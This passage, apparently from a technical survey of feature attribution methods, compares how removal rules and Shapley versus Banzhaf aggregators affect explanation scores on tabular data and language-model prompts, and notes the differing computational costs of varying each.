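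Covert and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the census data, where they measured distances between explanations. Fixed replacement values and values drawn uniformly gave very different scores from the other removal rules. The rules that took account of the data gave relatively similar scores, and those from two versions of the marginal rule were almost identical. Shapley and Banzhaf scores were also fairly close. For tabular data, the removal rule therefore probably matters more than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf. The results for the correlated classifiers in the previous section also support this.

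There is less evidence for language models, because most of these comparisons vary only the aggregator and remove text by deleting it. Deletion can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" appears to be John. Replacing the sentence with a placeholder might avoid this, but could distort the model's output in other ways. Varying both the removal rule and the aggregator on the same prompts would show which matters more.

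Checking the effect of the aggregator takes much less computation than checking the effect of the removal rule. As Liu and colleagues point out in their EASE work, an analyst who has evaluated a sample of subsets can reuse those evaluations to estimate several averages. Changing the removal rule changes u, so every subset needs a new evaluation.
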